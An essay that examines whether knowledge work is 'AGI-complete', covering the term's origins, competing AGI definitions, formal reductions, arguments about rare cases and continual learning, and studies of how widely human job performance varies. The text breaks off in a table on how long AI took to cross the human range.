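# AGI-Complete Work: Whether Knowledge Work Needs Near-General AI to Be Done at Human Level

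## What "AGI-complete" means

"AGI-complete" is an informal label for work that a machine could do as well as a person only if it had artificial general intelligence (AGI) or something close to it. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Forecasters of AI progress apply the label mainly to knowledge work, which consists mostly of handling information and can mostly be done at a computer. If a lot of knowledge work is AGI-complete, AI well short of AGI will help office workers for some time without replacing them.

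An analyst at a manufacturing firm writes a monthly report on why sales came in above or below forecast. She pulls the figures from the ledger and notices that one region looks wrong. She calls the regional manager, who is touchy about it, and learns that a clerk booked an invoice twice. She remembers that the sales director asked in March to see returns on a separate line. She decides to put a lost contract on page one, but not an exchange-rate effect. Spreadsheets have done the arithmetic for decades, but could a system do the whole report as well as she does, every month, without also being able to do nearly everything else that office workers do? If so, somebody can build and sell a sales-report machine long before anyone builds AGI. Otherwise, AI will become able to do her report at about the same time as most of her colleagues' work.

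### Where the label comes from

The older form of the term is "AI-complete", which the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from the theory of how hard problems are for computers. Erik Mueller called daydreaming another AI-complete problem in his 1987 doctoral thesis, *Daydreaming and Computation*, explaining that if we could solve any one problem in AI, we could solve all the others.

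The Jargon File, a glossary of hacker slang, added an entry in 1991 that defines the term rather differently. Roman Yampolskiy reprints it in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*. The entry calls a problem AI-complete if its solution "presupposes" a solution to the "strong AI problem", the building of a human-level intelligence. Its examples are seeing and understanding language as well as a human does. According to the entry, both may look like separable modules, but every attempt up to 1991 had failed because of the amount of context they seemed to need. Under Mueller's definition, solving one AI-complete problem gives you solutions to all the rest, whereas the Jargon File's definition implies that you can't solve one until you have human-level AI. People have shifted between the two meanings ever since.

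As "AGI" replaced "strong AI" as the usual name for the goal, people began using it in the label too. Yampolskiy describes a 2010 scheme by Demasi and colleagues in which "AGI-bound" problems require human-level intelligence and "AGI-hard" problems are at least as hard as any AGI-bound one. By late 2022, people who build products were using the term. Latent Space's *What is AGI-hard*, an essay for AI engineers, recommends it as a way to end arguments with anyone who dismisses a difficulty. If a feature is AGI-hard, the essay argues, a team shouldn't plan on having it without also having a plan for AGI. Its candidates include a language tutor who adjusts to a hesitant learner, a therapist as good as a human one and, more tentatively, a program that turns the tickets in a software team's tracker into code. People get paid to do these things, whereas the examples of 1991 were research problems.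 People on forums and in forecasting discussions use "AGI-complete" in a similar way today.

"AGI-complete" has no standard definition. The wiki on the forum LessWrong strictly defines the older term, "AI-complete", as a problem whose solution is equivalent to creating AGI. But according to the wiki, people mostly use the term to convey how hard something is.

### The analogy with complexity theory

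The borrowed idea is a reduction, an efficient method for rewriting any instance of one problem as an instance of another, so that solving the rewritten version solves the original. For example, a university that wants to schedule exams so that no student has two at once can draw a dot for each exam and join two dots whenever some student takes both. It then colours the dots so that joined dots always differ, with one colour per time slot. A good dot-colouring program can therefore also schedule exams, so colouring must be at least as hard as scheduling.

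A problem is *hard* for a class of problems when every problem in the class reduces to it. A hard problem is *complete* for the class when it also belongs to the class. Dot-colouring is complete for NP, the class of problems whose proposed answers a computer can check quickly, so a fast way of colouring dots would give a fast way of solving thousands of problems that don't involve colours.

For AI, the class is all the cognitive tasks that people can do. A task in this class is AGI-complete if every other task in the class can be recast as an instance of it. Yampolskiy, one of several researchers who have tried to make this formal, starts from the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge can't tell it from a person. The judge may ask anything, so any problem that can be written down can become a question in the test. Chess doesn't qualify, because a starting position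 on an ordinary board holds too little information to encode an arbitrary question.

The sales report is an awkward case. One could invent a company whose revenue depended on whether some theorem was true, so that explaining its sales would require proving the theorem, but real analysts don't work for companies like that. In everyday use, people rarely offer a reduction, and they treat "hard" and "complete" as synonyms. They usually mean that the task seems to require a little of every kind of ability.

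### What counts as AGI

A claim that some task requires AGI says little until someone fixes what AGI is, and the well-known definitions set quite different bars.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI reserves the term for highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". The yardstick is the economy. The definition is silent on which mental abilities the system has, and it doesn't exempt physical work. (The company seems to lean on the word less than it did: TechRadar noticed that its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, mentions AGI only in passing.)

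*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead defines AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It scores ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory, long-term storage of new memories, hearing and speed. These abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition, which psychologists developed from a century of test results. The score leaves out physical skills and the kind of specialised know-how that employers pay for. The paper distinguishes "human-level AI", its subject, from "economy-level AI", and states that the score doesn't directly predict automation. It uses the term "Replacement AI" for AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

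Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) replaces a single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. According to *AGI*, a briefing by METR, which evaluates AI systems, the lowest level, "Emerging", means matching unskilled people at non-physical tasks, and the highest, "Superhuman", means outperforming every skilled person. "Competent", the second level, starts at the median skilled adult, and "Virtuoso", the fourth, at the 99th percentile. DeepMind has since added *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which proposes a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. This brings the company closer to the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues.

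The ladder also has a second dimension, breadth. The version of the table in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists the chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo as "Virtuoso Narrow AI". Such systems are built or trained for one kind of task and can be better at it than nearly anyone alive. People use a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT for many kinds of task, but it need not be AGI, since it may do some of them badly.

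Now go back to the analyst and ask whether her report requires AGI.

If "Emerging" counts as AGI, the claim that the report requires AGI rules out only narrow tools, because DeepMind put the chatbots of 2023 at that level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) identifies "Competent" as the level closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. At that level, the claim means that whatever writes the report must also match the median skilled adult at most other non-physical work. Under the well-educated-adult definition, the claim is literally false, because part of the score is for keeping a beat and judging music, which aren't needed to explain a sales figure. That definition also scores long-term storage of new memories, which the report does need, given what the director asked for in March. The claim can therefore hold under this definition only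 if "or something close to it" covers a system that lacks the musical skills. The charter's definition includes nursing and bricklaying, which the report doesn't require.

Some definitions of AGI make the claim true by definition. METR uses "AGI" for AI that takes over the vast majority of non-physical work and does it as well as an expert would, even on complex projects that last for months. Under that definition, AI can't automate the vast majority of non-physical work before AGI, but it doesn't follow that the sales report, or any other particular piece of work, needs AGI. Other definitions support only the converse of the claim. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes one under which real human-level AI would necessarily mean that most paid tasks could be automated. One can accept that AGI could do most jobs and still reject the idea that an AI able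 to do a particular job must be AGI, which is what calling the job AGI-complete implies.

### Three readings of the label

Even people who agree on what AGI is can mean different things by "AGI-complete". Three readings matter here, and different evidence bears on each.

Under the equivalence reading, which is the strictest, a system that can do the task could thereby do every other cognitive task. This reading is the closest to the term's origin in complexity theory, and Mueller and the LessWrong definition both lean toward it. It is also very easy to refute, since a single system that writes excellent sales reports but can't follow a film would be a counterexample.

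The necessity reading is weaker. On this reading, any system that does the task at human level must have broad, near-general ability, though it may have gaps. This corresponds to the word "presupposes" in the Jargon File. A system that wrote excellent sales reports but was useless at everything else, as Deep Blue was outside chess, would count heavily against this reading. A general-purpose model that writes the report is much less clear evidence, because it is already broad and a defender can always answer that it must have been near-general. Nobody has settled how close to general a system must be to count as near-general, and unless someone measures the model's breadth separately from its success at the task, the necessity reading risks becoming impossible to refute.

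Forecasters often need only the timing reading, that AI will automate the task at about the time it automates most other cognitive work, and not much earlier. This reading implies nothing about how the system works internally, and it could be true even if a specialised system could do the task. For example, a system that only writes sales reports might be technically possible, but nobody thinks it worth building because the market is small and a general model will do the same work in a few years.

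Tom Davidson's work for the foundation Open Philanthropy shows why the dates matter. He asks how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AGI, which he defines as AI that could readily perform 100% of them. If most knowledge work is AGI-complete in the timing sense, a large block of the remaining tasks becomes automatable together near the end of that period, rather than at a steady rate.

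The readings are loosely connected. Equivalence implies necessity, since a system that can do everything is broad. Necessity makes the timing claim likely, because a system broad enough to do the report should also do much of the other work in the office. Cost, regulation or reluctance could still spread out the dates, though. The timing claim implies neither of the other readings.

### Tasks, jobs and the claim about knowledge work

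A task is one piece of work with a result that somebody can judge. A job is the set of tasks one worker is responsible for. Writing a sales report is a task, but an analyst's job also includes preparing the annual budget, supervising a trainee, and noticing that nobody has looked at warehouse costs for a year.

*A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, an essay from Second Thoughts, argues roughly that jobs include work that is on nobody's task list. Its example is radiologists, who analyse images but spend more of their time on other things, such as talking to patients and fellow clinicians. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, similarly observes that jobs involve working out what needs doing, coordinating with a team, and projects that run for days or weeks. A job can therefore be AGI-complete even when no single task in its written description is, if the hard part is deciding what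 the tasks are. One task that AI can't do can also keep a person in the job after AI has taken over the rest. People who argue about the label are often talking about different things, one about a whole job, such as accountancy, and the other about a single task, such as preparing a set of accounts.

For knowledge work as a whole, the claim worth testing is that much of it can't be done at human level by anything short of near-general AI, and so its automation will come late and mostly at once. This claim combines the necessity and timing readings and doesn't require equivalence. "Human level" also has to be defined relative to a particular worker, such as the weakest one an employer still keeps on, the median or the best. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) objects that without such a choice the phrase has no well-defined reference point.

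RethinkX's *Myth* (2026), from a think tank that studies technological disruption, argues the opposite, that AI can disrupt labour without being general. In its view, automating the economy requires machines that can perform the specific tasks that make up valuable work, not one mind that can do everything. The dispute is over whether such machines, or a broad model with gaps in its abilities, could do the analyst's full month of work, including dealing with the touchy regional manager.

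## The arguments for and against

The equivalence reading is precise enough to prove in principle for a particular task, and a few computer scientists have tried to set up the mathematics. Nobody has offered a proof of the necessity or timing readings, and the case for them rests on what office work is like.

### Formal theories of AI-completeness

In 2012, Yampolskiy made the most direct attempt to define "AI-complete". He starts with an imaginary function, the human oracle, which takes in a string of text and returns another, as a cooperative person would. One version, HumanBest, has every ability that any human has. Another, HumanAverage, returns the average decision of all human minds. An "AI problem" is any problem that a human oracle can solve. An AI problem is "AI-complete" if every other AI problem can be converted into it in polynomial time, which is the definition of NP-complete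 with AI problems in place of NP.

His short proof that the Turing test is AI-complete has two steps. First, the test is an AI problem because it demands human-like performance, which a human oracle delivers by definition. Second, to convert another AI problem into the test, the judge asks the problem's input string as a question and waits for its output string as the answer.

Yampolskiy classifies other problems by reduction. Question answering is AI-complete because you could pass the Turing test by feeding each of the judge's remarks to a perfect question-answering system and repeating its replies. He adds that the questions must be able to draw on earlier ones, because he thought machines of the time, such as IBM's quiz-playing Watson, could already handle stand-alone questions. Understanding speech is AI-complete because text-to-speech software can turn any written question into a spoken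 one. Programming is at least as hard as the Turing test, since you could turn each of the judge's remarks into an assignment to write a program that replies as an average person would. But no human can complete some programming assignments, so programming falls outside the class of AI problems, and Yampolskiy labels it AI-hard rather than AI-complete.

This result is less informative than the one it is modelled on in complexity theory. Dot-colouring looks like a self-contained puzzle, so it is surprising that one can rewrite exam timetabling and thousands of other problems as colouring. The Turing test is designed to be open-ended, and the proof adds little to that. The result also depends on the choice of oracle. If the standard is HumanBest, the machine must answer every question that any expert could answer, and no actual person would pass. If the machine only has to seem like an ordinary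 person, it can respond to a question about algebraic topology as most people would, by saying it doesn't know, without solving the problem.

The definitions also require success on every possible instance of a problem, which is far more than employers pay for. In early 2026 Todd rated AI as expert-level at coding tasks lasting several hours, but worse than almost all humans at some other things, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. His rating does not contradict the theorem about programming, since no system could complete every conceivable assignment, but the theorem has little bearing on paid programming.

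Five years before Yampolskiy's paper, Dafna Shahaf and Eyal Amir studied how much human help a problem takes. They modelled a computer that can stop to ask a person questions. In the simplest version, the person answers correctly and at once. In others, as Yampolskiy recounts, the person takes time, is right only with some probability, or does better for a reward. *Toward Theoretical Techniques for Measuring the Use of Human Effort* (Crouser, Franklin and colleagues, 2017) applies the model to software for cybersecurity analysts. It describes the work a procedure requires as a pair, ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩, where Φ_H is the number of questions the computer asks the person, which depends on the input, and Φ_M is the amount of computing. The complexity of a problem is the least work that any correct procedure could require.

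A computer could take a Turing test of n sentences by passing each sentence to a hidden person. It would ask the person n questions whether or not the person remembers the conversation. If the person remembers it, the computer transmits n sentences in total. If the person forgets everything between questions, the computer has to resend the conversation so far each time, for a total of 1 + 2 + ... + n, or n(n + 1)/2, sentences. For a conversation of 20 sentences, that is 210 transmitted sentences instead of 20.

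Researchers can use this framework to compare how much human effort problems require, but not to establish that a problem requires any. The measure is the minimum human effort over all correct procedures, including those nobody has invented yet. If a computer could in principle do everything that people do at a desk, then every desk task has some procedure with Φ_H = 0. Any published figure for human effort therefore describes the best known method, and it drops when somebody finds one that needs less.

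John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, was cautious about the idea of AI-completeness. In *AI-completeness* (McCarthy, 2007), a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, he called the idea worthwhile even though nobody had proved anything AI-complete. His own candidate was deciding whether a sentence of first-order logic is valid. No program can do that for every sentence, and there is no reason to think a person can either, so the candidate has the same problem as programming.

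The day before, on the same list, the mathematician Timothy Chow (2007) had suggested in *AI-completeness* a looser definition that fits present-day AI rather well. He counts a problem as AI-complete if the *methods* that produce a solver for it would also produce a solver for any other problem that requires intelligence, even if the first solver couldn't solve those other problems itself. For example, if the training methods behind a good contract-drafting system would also yield a good purchasing system and a good sales analyst, all three would become possible at about the same time, although none could do another's job. This gives the timing reading a basis that doesn't depend on equivalence or necessity.

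### The inbox reduction

The Turing test construction also works on an ordinary job. Suppose an executive assistant has to answer every message that reaches an executive's inbox, and a system can do this perfectly. A user who wants to find the flaw in a proof could email the system, "Before my three o'clock, please find the flaw in the attached proof and send me two lines on it." Writing this takes hardly longer than copying out the proof, so the conversion is fast. The user then deletes the greeting from the reply and has the answer. The same procedure works if the attachment is a contract in Portuguese, a photograph of a rash or the accounts of a failing subsidiary. A perfect inbox system could therefore do every cognitive task that anyone can put in an email, so the assistant's job is AGI-complete under the equivalence reading.

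Real assistants, though, get a limited range of messages, mostly about meetings, travel and documents. Luis von Ahn and colleagues allowed for this in a 2003 definition that Yampolskiy quotes but doesn't adopt. They define an AI problem as a set of instances, the correct answers, and a probability distribution for how often each instance occurs. A program solves the problem if, within a time limit, it answers correctly with probability at least δ on instances drawn from that distribution. Suppose the executive gets 2,000 messages a month, and one of them requires something far outside the assistant's usual work. A system that fails on that message and handles the rest correctly scores 99.95%. If a good human assistant gets 98% right, the system scores higher than she does even if it can't read a proof.

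The reduction also fails at its last step, which deletes the greeting from the assistant's reply and treats the rest as the answer. A sensible assistant who receives a proof replies that she has forwarded it to someone in research. That is the right reply by the standards of her job, but it contains a referral instead of an answer. She may also refuse, or ask what the proof is for. HumanBest could do the job in the reduction, but the assistants employers hire are imperfect.

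The inbox reduction proves equivalence for an idealised task but does not settle whether it holds for the real one. It does draw attention to rare messages, however. The one in 2,000 might be a forged request to pay a supplier's $400,000 into a new bank account, and would then matter more than the other 1,999 together. A success rate that gives every message equal weight does not reflect this difference.

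### Reasons to think that office work needs general ability

Most of the informal arguments start from such exceptions. In the example of the analyst's monthly sales report, suppose 500 odd things could affect the figures, each independently and with a 1-in-500 chance in any month. She would meet one a month on average, and at least one in about 63% of months. If engineers prepared a narrow system for the 50 oddities they could think of, the average number it wasn't prepared for would fall only from 1 to 0.9 a month. To do her job, a system has to cope with cases that nobody listed, which may involve tax law, a flood or a dispute between two departments. People make the same argument about driving. The argument supports the necessity reading, and it worries some of the people who build AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that current models "generalize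 dramatically worse than people".

A system doesn't have to handle unusual cases itself if it can detect them and refer them to a person. One experienced analyst could then handle the exceptions from twenty automated reports. This would work poorly if the system missed the exceptions, and Todd's list of things AI was still bad at in early 2026 includes judging how confident to be in a statement.

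The rare-case argument is strongest against systems that can't distinguish an unusual month from a normal one, and weaker against a broad model that has gaps but can roughly identify them.

A related argument starts from the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that we can know more than we can tell. Economists built a theory of automation on this idea. Somebody has to state the rules of a task to program it, and experienced workers often can't state the rules they follow, so machines would take the routine tasks and leave the rest to people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* describes this theory and a similar claim that machines struggle wherever a task needs social intelligence. It rejects attempts to set fixed limits of this kind, because technology has kept passing them. The theory's weak point is the premise that somebody must state the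 rules. Systems that learn from examples, such as modern translation software, don't need the rules stated.

Part of the argument survives, because some of what the analyst knows is neither a rule nor a skill. Nobody wrote down the sales director's request in March about returns, so an AI couldn't learn about it from any amount of training on other companies' reports. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, thinks that, outside coding, missing context and trouble with particular chores limit AI more than a lack of intelligence does, and that much of this can be solved quickly with some work. If he is right, missing context gives little support to the necessity reading. A brilliant new hire wouldn't know about the request either, and she would need access to the director. Missing context could still support the timing reading if offices everywhere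 are waiting for the same improvements in AI's access to their records and conversations.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, focuses instead on continual learning, which he calls "a huge bottleneck". An employee is often not much use in her first month, but she becomes valuable by building up context, examining her own failures and picking up small improvements. Patel argues that a model stays at the level it had on its first day, however often its user corrects it. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise identify long-term memory storage as a critical deficit of the models they scored in 2025. Chow pointed out in another message to the list that people do some kinds of work well only over years, so a test that lasts an afternoon won't show whether a machine can do them.

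This argument bears on both the necessity and timing readings. If a job takes six months to learn and nobody can write the lessons down in advance, then whatever does the job must be able to learn it. A system that could learn the analyst's work by doing it could presumably learn the purchasing manager's too, so a single advance would make many jobs automatable at once.

An AI system may not have to learn as a person does. It can keep notes and reread them each morning. A company that runs 10,000 copies can collect the corrections from all of them and retrain the model every few weeks, which no human workforce can do. These substitutes may be good enough for some jobs years before others. Patel himself expects continual learning to arrive in stages, and if it does, AI will become able to do the jobs that depend on it at different times.

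*Will we ever run out of new jobs* extends the learning argument beyond existing jobs. It argues that people have kept moving into new tasks as machines took over old ones, and will run out of new tasks only when AI surpasses them in fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems without relying on acquired knowledge. This supports a claim about when AI could take over knowledge work as a whole, but an old task like the sales report could still be automated early.

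Knowledge work also involves deciding what is worth doing. The analyst put a lost contract on page one and left out an exchange-rate effect. To choose well, she needed some idea of what the directors worry about, what they already know and what they could still change. That seems to draw on almost everything she knows about the firm, which favours the necessity reading. A machine also has no set of correct answers from which to learn the choice. On the other hand, companies already turn a lot of judgment into convention. Auditors, for instance, often start from a fixed percentage of profit when they decide which errors are big enough to matter. A machine could also draft five front pages and let the director pick. The director would still supply the judgment, but it would take only two minutes, and the analyst's job may still disappear.

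Dealing with other people raises a distinct difficulty because they react to what the assistant does. A dishonest supplier who discovers that it approves any invoice under $500 can send many invoices for $499. The messages then no longer come from a fixed distribution, because an opponent is choosing them, and the assistant needs something closer to the all-round competence of the inbox reduction. Todd lists adversarial dealings among the weaknesses of AI in early 2026, giving the example of running a vending machine while someone tries to scam the operator. This is good support for the necessity reading in jobs that involve a lot of bargaining or fraud. However, employers can use the same safeguards they use for human staff, who also fall for scams, by capping what one person can approve and requiring a second signature.

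### Getting round the hard part

Those who reject the claim often say that nobody needs to automate a job the way a person does it. The simplest approach is to split the job among several programs, none of them close to general. One pulls the sales figures, another flags anomalies, and a third drafts the text. Eyal Amir was sceptical of this as a research strategy. According to *Hard Problems for Artificial Intelligence, Easy Problems for Humans*, a University of Illinois summary of his project, he thought that solving the elements of AI problems in isolation missed the underlying computational issue.

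Chow gives an example of how splitting a job can mislead. Another member of the list had mentioned a neural network that predicted films' earnings better than people could. Chow replied that two or three people first had to read the screenplay or watch the film, pick out its features and score them, including details such as the emotional connection between two characters in a given scene. The network then calculated its predictions from their scores. In Shahaf and Amir's terms, Φ_H was still well above zero, and people were still answering the difficult questions. Splitting a job counts against the necessity reading only if narrow systems end up doing all the parts, including deciding what the parts are and fitting the results together.

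Redesign can remove the hard part of a task. Manufacturers agreed to print barcodes on their tins, so shops never needed a machine that could recognise a tin of tomatoes by sight. The analyst's firm could make its ledger reject a second copy of an invoice, so nobody would have to ring the touchy regional manager about it. A defender of the necessity reading can fairly answer that no machine has done the original task at human level. But the timing reading would still be wrong, because the work has disappeared earlier than that reading predicts. Redesign also needs everyone involved to cooperate, and a firm can impose a form on its own clerks more easily than on its customers, who will keep writing in their own words.

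RethinkX expects many narrow AI skills to disrupt labour in combination, so that AGI, if it ever arrives, would only speed up a disruption already under way. Its main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins at close to experimental accuracy and can do nothing else. Where a robot isn't yet good enough, a person can operate it remotely while the AI learns from the recorded movements.

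AlphaFold shows that some difficult intellectual tasks don't need general intelligence, but it is weaker evidence about whole jobs, because biologists still decide which proteins to study and what to do about the results. Remote operation has the same drawback as the film predictor, since a person supplies whatever the machine lacks. Teaching machines one skill at a time is also expensive. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, a forum discussion, one passage treats the effort spent building special training environments for leading models as a sign that they lack the core ability to learn that an AGI must have. Another gives the example of robots, where developers without a humanlike learner have to go into a thousand homes to teach a machine to pick up dishes or fold laundry. Developers will pay for that when the market is as large as housework, but probably not to automate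 one manufacturer's sales reports.

Some AI systems could fall between narrow and fully general. *Broadly human level, cognitively complete AGI*, a forum post, distinguishes AI that can automate a large part of the economy from AI that has all the human mental faculties in proportion, and suggests that the first kind might not be particularly general. Todd similarly allows that a system could be superb at scientific research but unable to do most other jobs. He also thinks that AI could automate AI research before most other work, and that fully general AI might follow soon after. If so, one very demanding job would be automated early, contrary to the necessity reading, and the rest would follow at around the same time, much as the timing reading predicts.

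The last argument against the claim is that a firm may choose a machine that does worse work because it costs less. Suppose that the analyst's monthly report costs $400 in wages and contains a serious error one month in 50, while a machine's report costs $5 and contains one every ten months. If a serious error costs the firm $2,000, the expected monthly cost is $440 with the analyst and $205 with the machine, so the firm switches to the machine. If an error costs $10,000, the expected costs are $600 and $1,005, and the analyst keeps the task. The two are equal when an error costs about $4,900. This argument doesn't affect the necessity reading, because the machine never reached the analyst's level. But it's a serious problem for the timing reading, since cheap, mediocre systems could take over low-stakes work long before any system can match people at the rest.

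### Ng's test

The AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026), in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, proposes using work as the test. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work without revealing it in advance. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Ng prefers this to the original Turing test because imitating human typing errors did a lot to fool the judges in an actual competition.

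Ng defends the test by saying that a computer as intelligent as people should surely be able to do the work of someone you might hire. But to certify a machine as AGI, he needs to show the converse, that a machine able to do the job must be AGI, which is the point in dispute. A company could build a system that does call-centre work very well and can do nothing else, and it would pass if the judge happened to choose that work.

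Ng guards against this by keeping the choice of job secret. Because the judge may choose any work, a developer can't prepare for one job, and the result is some evidence of breadth even if no single job is AGI-complete. A single trial is weak evidence, though. A machine that can do 80% of the jobs judges might choose has an 80% chance of passing once, but only about an 11% chance of passing ten independent trials (0.8 to the power of ten). With enough trials, the test would measure how much remote work a machine can do, including some of the learning that Patel thinks is missing. It would not show whether doing any one of those jobs requires the ability to do the others.

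### What would count as evidence

The strongest evidence against the necessity reading would be a system that does a whole job at a stated human level for many months but does poorly on separate tests of most other cognitive work. Someone would have to check that no person was quietly doing the difficult part, as in the film example. Engineers could try to build such a system by training a small model to imitate a large one on a single kind of work. If the small model handled the analyst's month, including the odd cases, as well as the median analyst but did very badly with an executive's inbox, then the analyst's job wouldn't need near-general ability, even though a general-purpose model had helped to build the system.

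The case that human-level knowledge work needs near-general AI would be stronger if small models repeatedly handled a job's routine months but began failing in the unusual ones as soon as they lost abilities that seemed irrelevant to the job. It would also be stronger if, across many systems, measured breadth of ability predicted success at a job better than the amount of training on that job did.

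Testing the timing reading requires dates for many different jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* suggests picking tasks that people do at work, measuring how well AI does them, and repeating the exercise regularly. If researchers did this for a hundred office jobs and most crossed the same threshold within a year or two of each other, the timing reading would look right. If the jobs crossed it at a steady rate over fifteen years, that would count heavily against the reading. The researchers would need to record when employers handed the work over as well as when AI became able to do it, because a licensing rule can delay the use of a capable system, and employers may adopt a poor one because its price is low.

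## How widely people differ at the same work

Testing whether AI does a job at human level means comparing it with a person, and people in the same job differ a great deal. Suppose the manufacturing firm employs eight sales analysts instead of one. The newest copies the ledger figures into a template and adds a sentence on each region. The best once worked out from a pattern of returns that a product was faulty, two months before the engineers did. Both are paid to do the job, so doing it "as well as a person" could mean as well as either of them.

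People who compare AI with humans mostly use one of these thresholds:

- a beginner, who has just learned the rules or had a few minutes' practice
- the lowest employed worker, meaning the weakest one an employer still keeps on
- the median worker in the occupation
- an expert, usually an experienced professional, as in OpenAI's test GDPval
- the best person alive

A paying client instead judges whether the result is good enough to accept, a standard that doesn't correspond to any fixed point in the range of human performance.

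The choice of threshold would hardly matter if everyone did a job about equally well. Psychologists who study hiring have spent decades measuring how much performance varies among workers in the same job.

### How much output varies

In *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990) tested whether workers' output differs more in jobs that require them to process more information. They measured the standard deviation of output (roughly, how far a typical worker is from the average) as a percentage of average output. It rose from about 19% in the simplest jobs to 32% in the middle group and 48% in the most complex. Sales jobs, which they treated separately, had considerably larger spreads.

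According to Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), the three groups correspond roughly to unskilled and semi-skilled work, skilled work, and managerial and professional work. The figures are averages over studies that measured or counted each employee's output. Much knowledge work, but not all, belongs in the top group. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a literature review by Daniel and Todd, mentions file clerks and proofreaders among the simpler jobs in the 1990 data.

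This example uses an average output of 100 and assumes that output follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), so the 10th and 90th percentiles are 1.28 standard deviations below and above the average. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical AI system whose output is 60.

| Complexity of job | Example | Standard deviation | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | People whom the AI outperforms |
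|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Mail carrier | 19 | 76 | 124 | 2% |
| Medium | Cook | 32 | 59 | 141 | 11% |
| High | Physician | 48 | 39 | 161 | 20% |

The AI is 40% less productive than the average worker in every row. Hardly anyone in the simple job is that unproductive, so the system isn't human-level there by any useful threshold. In the complex job it outperforms one person in five, which puts it well above the 10th percentile but far below the median. People could truthfully say that it has or hasn't reached human level in that job, depending on which of those thresholds they use.

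A wider spread also means that, at a given rate of progress, AI would take longer to get from the 10th percentile to the 90th. It would have to gain about 49 points in the simple job and 123 in the complex one. At 20 points a year, that would take about two and a half years for the simple job and six for the complex one.

Daniel and Todd point out that the table's 1990 figures describe everyone who applies for a job, including people who don't get it. If a firm could hire exactly the better half of its applicants, its weakest employee would produce 100, and an AI at 60 would be worse than all of its employees. But hiring is far less accurate than that. Schmidt and Hunter put the correlation between a test of general mental ability and later job performance at .51, and the best pair of selection methods they examined reached only .65. Some weak applicants are hired, so a firm's weakest employee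 falls somewhere between its weakest applicant and 100, at a level that varies from firm to firm.

A bigger problem is that the underlying studies count output, which is a poor way to judge a machine. If the AI's 60 meant that it finished 60 sound reports in the time an average analyst took to finish 100, the firm could run a second copy and get 120. The shortfall bears on whether the work is AGI-complete only if 60 measures the quality of each report, because producing more reports doesn't make up for poor quality. The spread in quality could be wider or narrower than the spread in output.

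### The shape of the distribution

The bell curve in the table is an assumption, and it is probably wrong for complex work. With a standard deviation of 48, it implies that about 2% of people have negative output. Daniel and Todd report that output in the 1990 study looked normally distributed in the simpler jobs but not in the most complex ones.

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, argued that individual performance generally follows a power law, a distribution in which a small elite produces a large part of the total and extreme outliers are routine. Their 198 samples covered 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. In the largest of their five studies, they counted the papers that 490,185 authors had published over nine and a half years in the top five journals in each of 54 academic fields. A power law fitted the counts better than a normal curve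 in every field.

Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that many of the extreme results were due to the choice of measure. They set out seven requirements for a fair measure, including that it cover the full range of performers, cover the full range of what they do, and compare only people in comparable jobs. In their own data, from workplaces, laboratories, sport and computer simulations, measures that came closer to meeting the requirements fitted a normal curve better. The journal study fails at least the first two of these three requirements, because everyone in it had at least one paper in a top journal, and a count of such papers ignores teaching, supervision and everything else that researchers do.

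Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal*, later compared seven candidate shapes instead of two. Their 229 samples included some ordinary occupations, such as bank tellers, call-centre staff and grocery checkers. An exponential tail, which is longer than a normal curve's but falls off faster than a power law's, fit best in 75% of the samples. They attribute this shape to some people steadily adding more output in each period than others, with no runaway success. That explanation seems plausible for most office work. However, they measured cumulative results, so some of Beck and colleagues' objections still apply.

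Distributions described as "heavy-tailed" vary widely in how much of the total comes from the top performers. In Daniel and Todd's figures, the top 1% of workers in medium-complexity jobs account for 3.7% of output, and the top 1% of scientists with long careers account for 4% of papers. Among companies funded by the startup investor Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than 80% of the value, though a good deal of this may be due to luck.

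The shape of the distribution makes almost no difference for the AI at 60. Suppose that output in the complex job has the same average and standard deviation but follows a lognormal distribution, which can't go below zero and has a longer upper tail. The AI then outperforms 19% of people instead of 20%. But the best person in a thousand produces about 370, compared with about 250 under a normal distribution. The dispute over the shape therefore matters a lot if the threshold is the best person alive but very little if it is the weakest employee.

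### How long AI took to cross the range

If the human range is wide, AI should take a long time to go from matching a beginner to beating everybody. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has dated when AI reached each end of the range for several tasks.

| Task | Lower level reached | Upper level reached | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the champion, 1994 | About 38 |
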